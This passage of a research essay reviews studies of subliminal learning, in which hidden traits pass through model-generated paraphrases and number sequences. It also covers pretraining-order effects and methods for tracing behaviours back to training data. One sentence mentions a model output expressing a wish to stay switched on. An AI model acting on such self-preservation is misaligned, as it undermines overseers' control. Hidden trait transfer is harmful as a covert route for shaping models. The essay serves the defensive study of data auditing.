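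Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. They told a small OpenAI model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences as faithfully as possible. Other models checked that the meaning had not changed. Some of the sentences were unrelated to animals, while others insulted the animal, such as one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how much more often a model chose the animal after training on these paraphrases than after training on a neutral model's paraphrases.

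| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

A perfect classifier of stance would have labeled the second set of dolphin sentences as hostile to dolphins, but the model came to like dolphins more. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals. Gisler and colleagues read the insult paraphrases that a second model had flagged and found nine that softened or reversed the insult. They did not have people check the paraphrases in general, so small differences in meaning remain possible.

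van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the original effect with number sequences and extended it to politicians. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a version that admired him, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. But Ministral 8B was almost unaffected by any of the data, and Qwen named dogs, elephants and tigers less often after training on numbers meant to promote them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits often increase more than the one the first model had, so even knowing the source of the data may not be enough to predict the result.

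Some researchers think the effect depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, known as LoRA. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without it.

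Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a reason not to dismiss subliminal learning as an artifact. They could recover the hidden trait even from datasets that had no visible effect on a model. When they changed the training, for example by adjusting only the numbers that represent each token, the trait appeared even in models that had seemed unaffected. The data therefore contained the information, and whether a model picked it up depended on how they trained it.

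Subliminal learning matters more for text written by language models than for text written by people, because it relies on a model's own habits of word choice. It usually needs a teacher and student that started as the same model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found weaker transfer between different models. Subliminal learning therefore gives little reason to reject an inventory of most human-written web pages, but more reason to reject one of post-training data generated by a developer's own model.

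### The same text in a different order

Most of these experiments fine-tune a finished model on a small, uniform dataset, whereas pretraining mixes text from a vast number of authors. Minder and colleagues tested pretraining directly, training 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of text. In about 10% of the documents, they inserted short first-person reflections evaluating the content against a written set of values. The reflections increased the amount of training text by only 0.55%.

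One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only near the end, but both were trained on exactly the same tokens overall. After identical post-training, the first model gave truthfulness and justice the highest priority in moral dilemmas, while the second favored learning and creativity. The first was also 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices. Even a perfect inventory of the training data would have been identical for both models, so it could not have predicted these differences.

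Minder and colleagues also trained a model without the harmful documents their classifier had found. It still prioritized learning and creativity, like the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. They had a complete count for this category, but it was not the one that shaped these priorities.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pretrained models represent five moral foundations separately, before any post-training. This makes the foundations better candidates for an inventory than arbitrarily chosen categories, although a model can represent a value without acting on it.

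### Starting from the model

Another approach starts with something a model does and looks for the text responsible. Training on a passage moves the model's parameters in a certain direction, which researchers call its gradient. A simple score for how strongly a document d supports an output y multiplies the two gradients:

score(d, y) = g(d) · g(y)

If the score is positive, a small training step on the document makes the output more likely. More exact methods also correct for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. Researchers used this approach to connect a model's output expressing a wish to stay switched on with the story about a man dying of thirst.

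A high score does not prove that a document caused the behavior. Nadaf measured how strongly the first training step on different datasets pushed a model toward misaligned answers. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, ordinary chat scored 0.023 and insecure code 0.019, so ranking by this score would make the chat look like the likelier cause. The comparison worked when the code was identical, with insecure code scoring slightly higher than the same code given an educational purpose.

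A safer check is to remove the suspected documents and train again. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on two traits, evil and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and tests the ranking this way. The researchers note that examples in the same category contribute unequally, so their number is a poor measure of their combined effect.

Tracing a behavior back to training data requires access to the model and the data, and calculating gradients for billions of documents takes a lot of compute. Tracing still requires categories, since someone has to decide which behavior to trace. But a developer may find it easier to list the behaviors that worry them than to list every kind of text that could cause those behaviors.

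Hu and colleagues' method can find a trait that nobody has specified in advance. It searches for the instruction that would best explain a dataset if a given model had written the data. The program first adjusts a set of numbers that stands in for an instruction, then has the model put this into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. For number sequences from models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven standard methods never did. It also worked on selected subsets of real preference data. However, a web corpus has no single instruction behind it, so the method is better suited to checking small datasets than to surveying pretraining text.

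### Testing one content at a time

Controlled training can show that a kind of content matters even when no one knows how common it is. Tice and colleagues did this for text about AI, and Minder and colleagues did it for reflections on values. Testing each kind of content requires training at least one extra model, and usually more to measure how much results vary by chance. Since effects can depend on model size, timing and post-training, a result from a small model may not apply to a large one.

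Researchers could make a partial inventory of the contents that shape a model's values. They would first test in a controlled experiment whether an idea, attitude or narrative affects a model, then use a classifier and a random sample to estimate how often it appears in other corpora. The estimate would show how much of it a new model would be trained on, but researchers would still need to test its effect on that model.

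### Three different conclusions

The sceptical argument can support three conclusions, which need different evidence.

The claim that lexical search cannot inventory a corpus's contents is well supported for norms, personas and attitudes, because authors can express them without any particular words. The claim doesn't apply to contents with fixed wording, such as the standard phrases of chatbots.

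It seems that no method could produce a complete inventory, even with a perfect reader. People can always invent new norms, personas have no natural unit for counting, and harmless facts can matter in combinations that nobody thought to list. A complete inventory of a closed list, such as stances on eight policy issues, is possible in principle, but such a list leaves out most of what could shape a model.

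A partial inventory could still be useful. Ceron and colleagues can't say where a model's political views come from, but a developer could use their method to check whether a new dataset is more hostile to immigration than the last one. The developer would need a clear definition of that hostility, a random sample and human labels to check the classifier, but not a list of everything else in the data.
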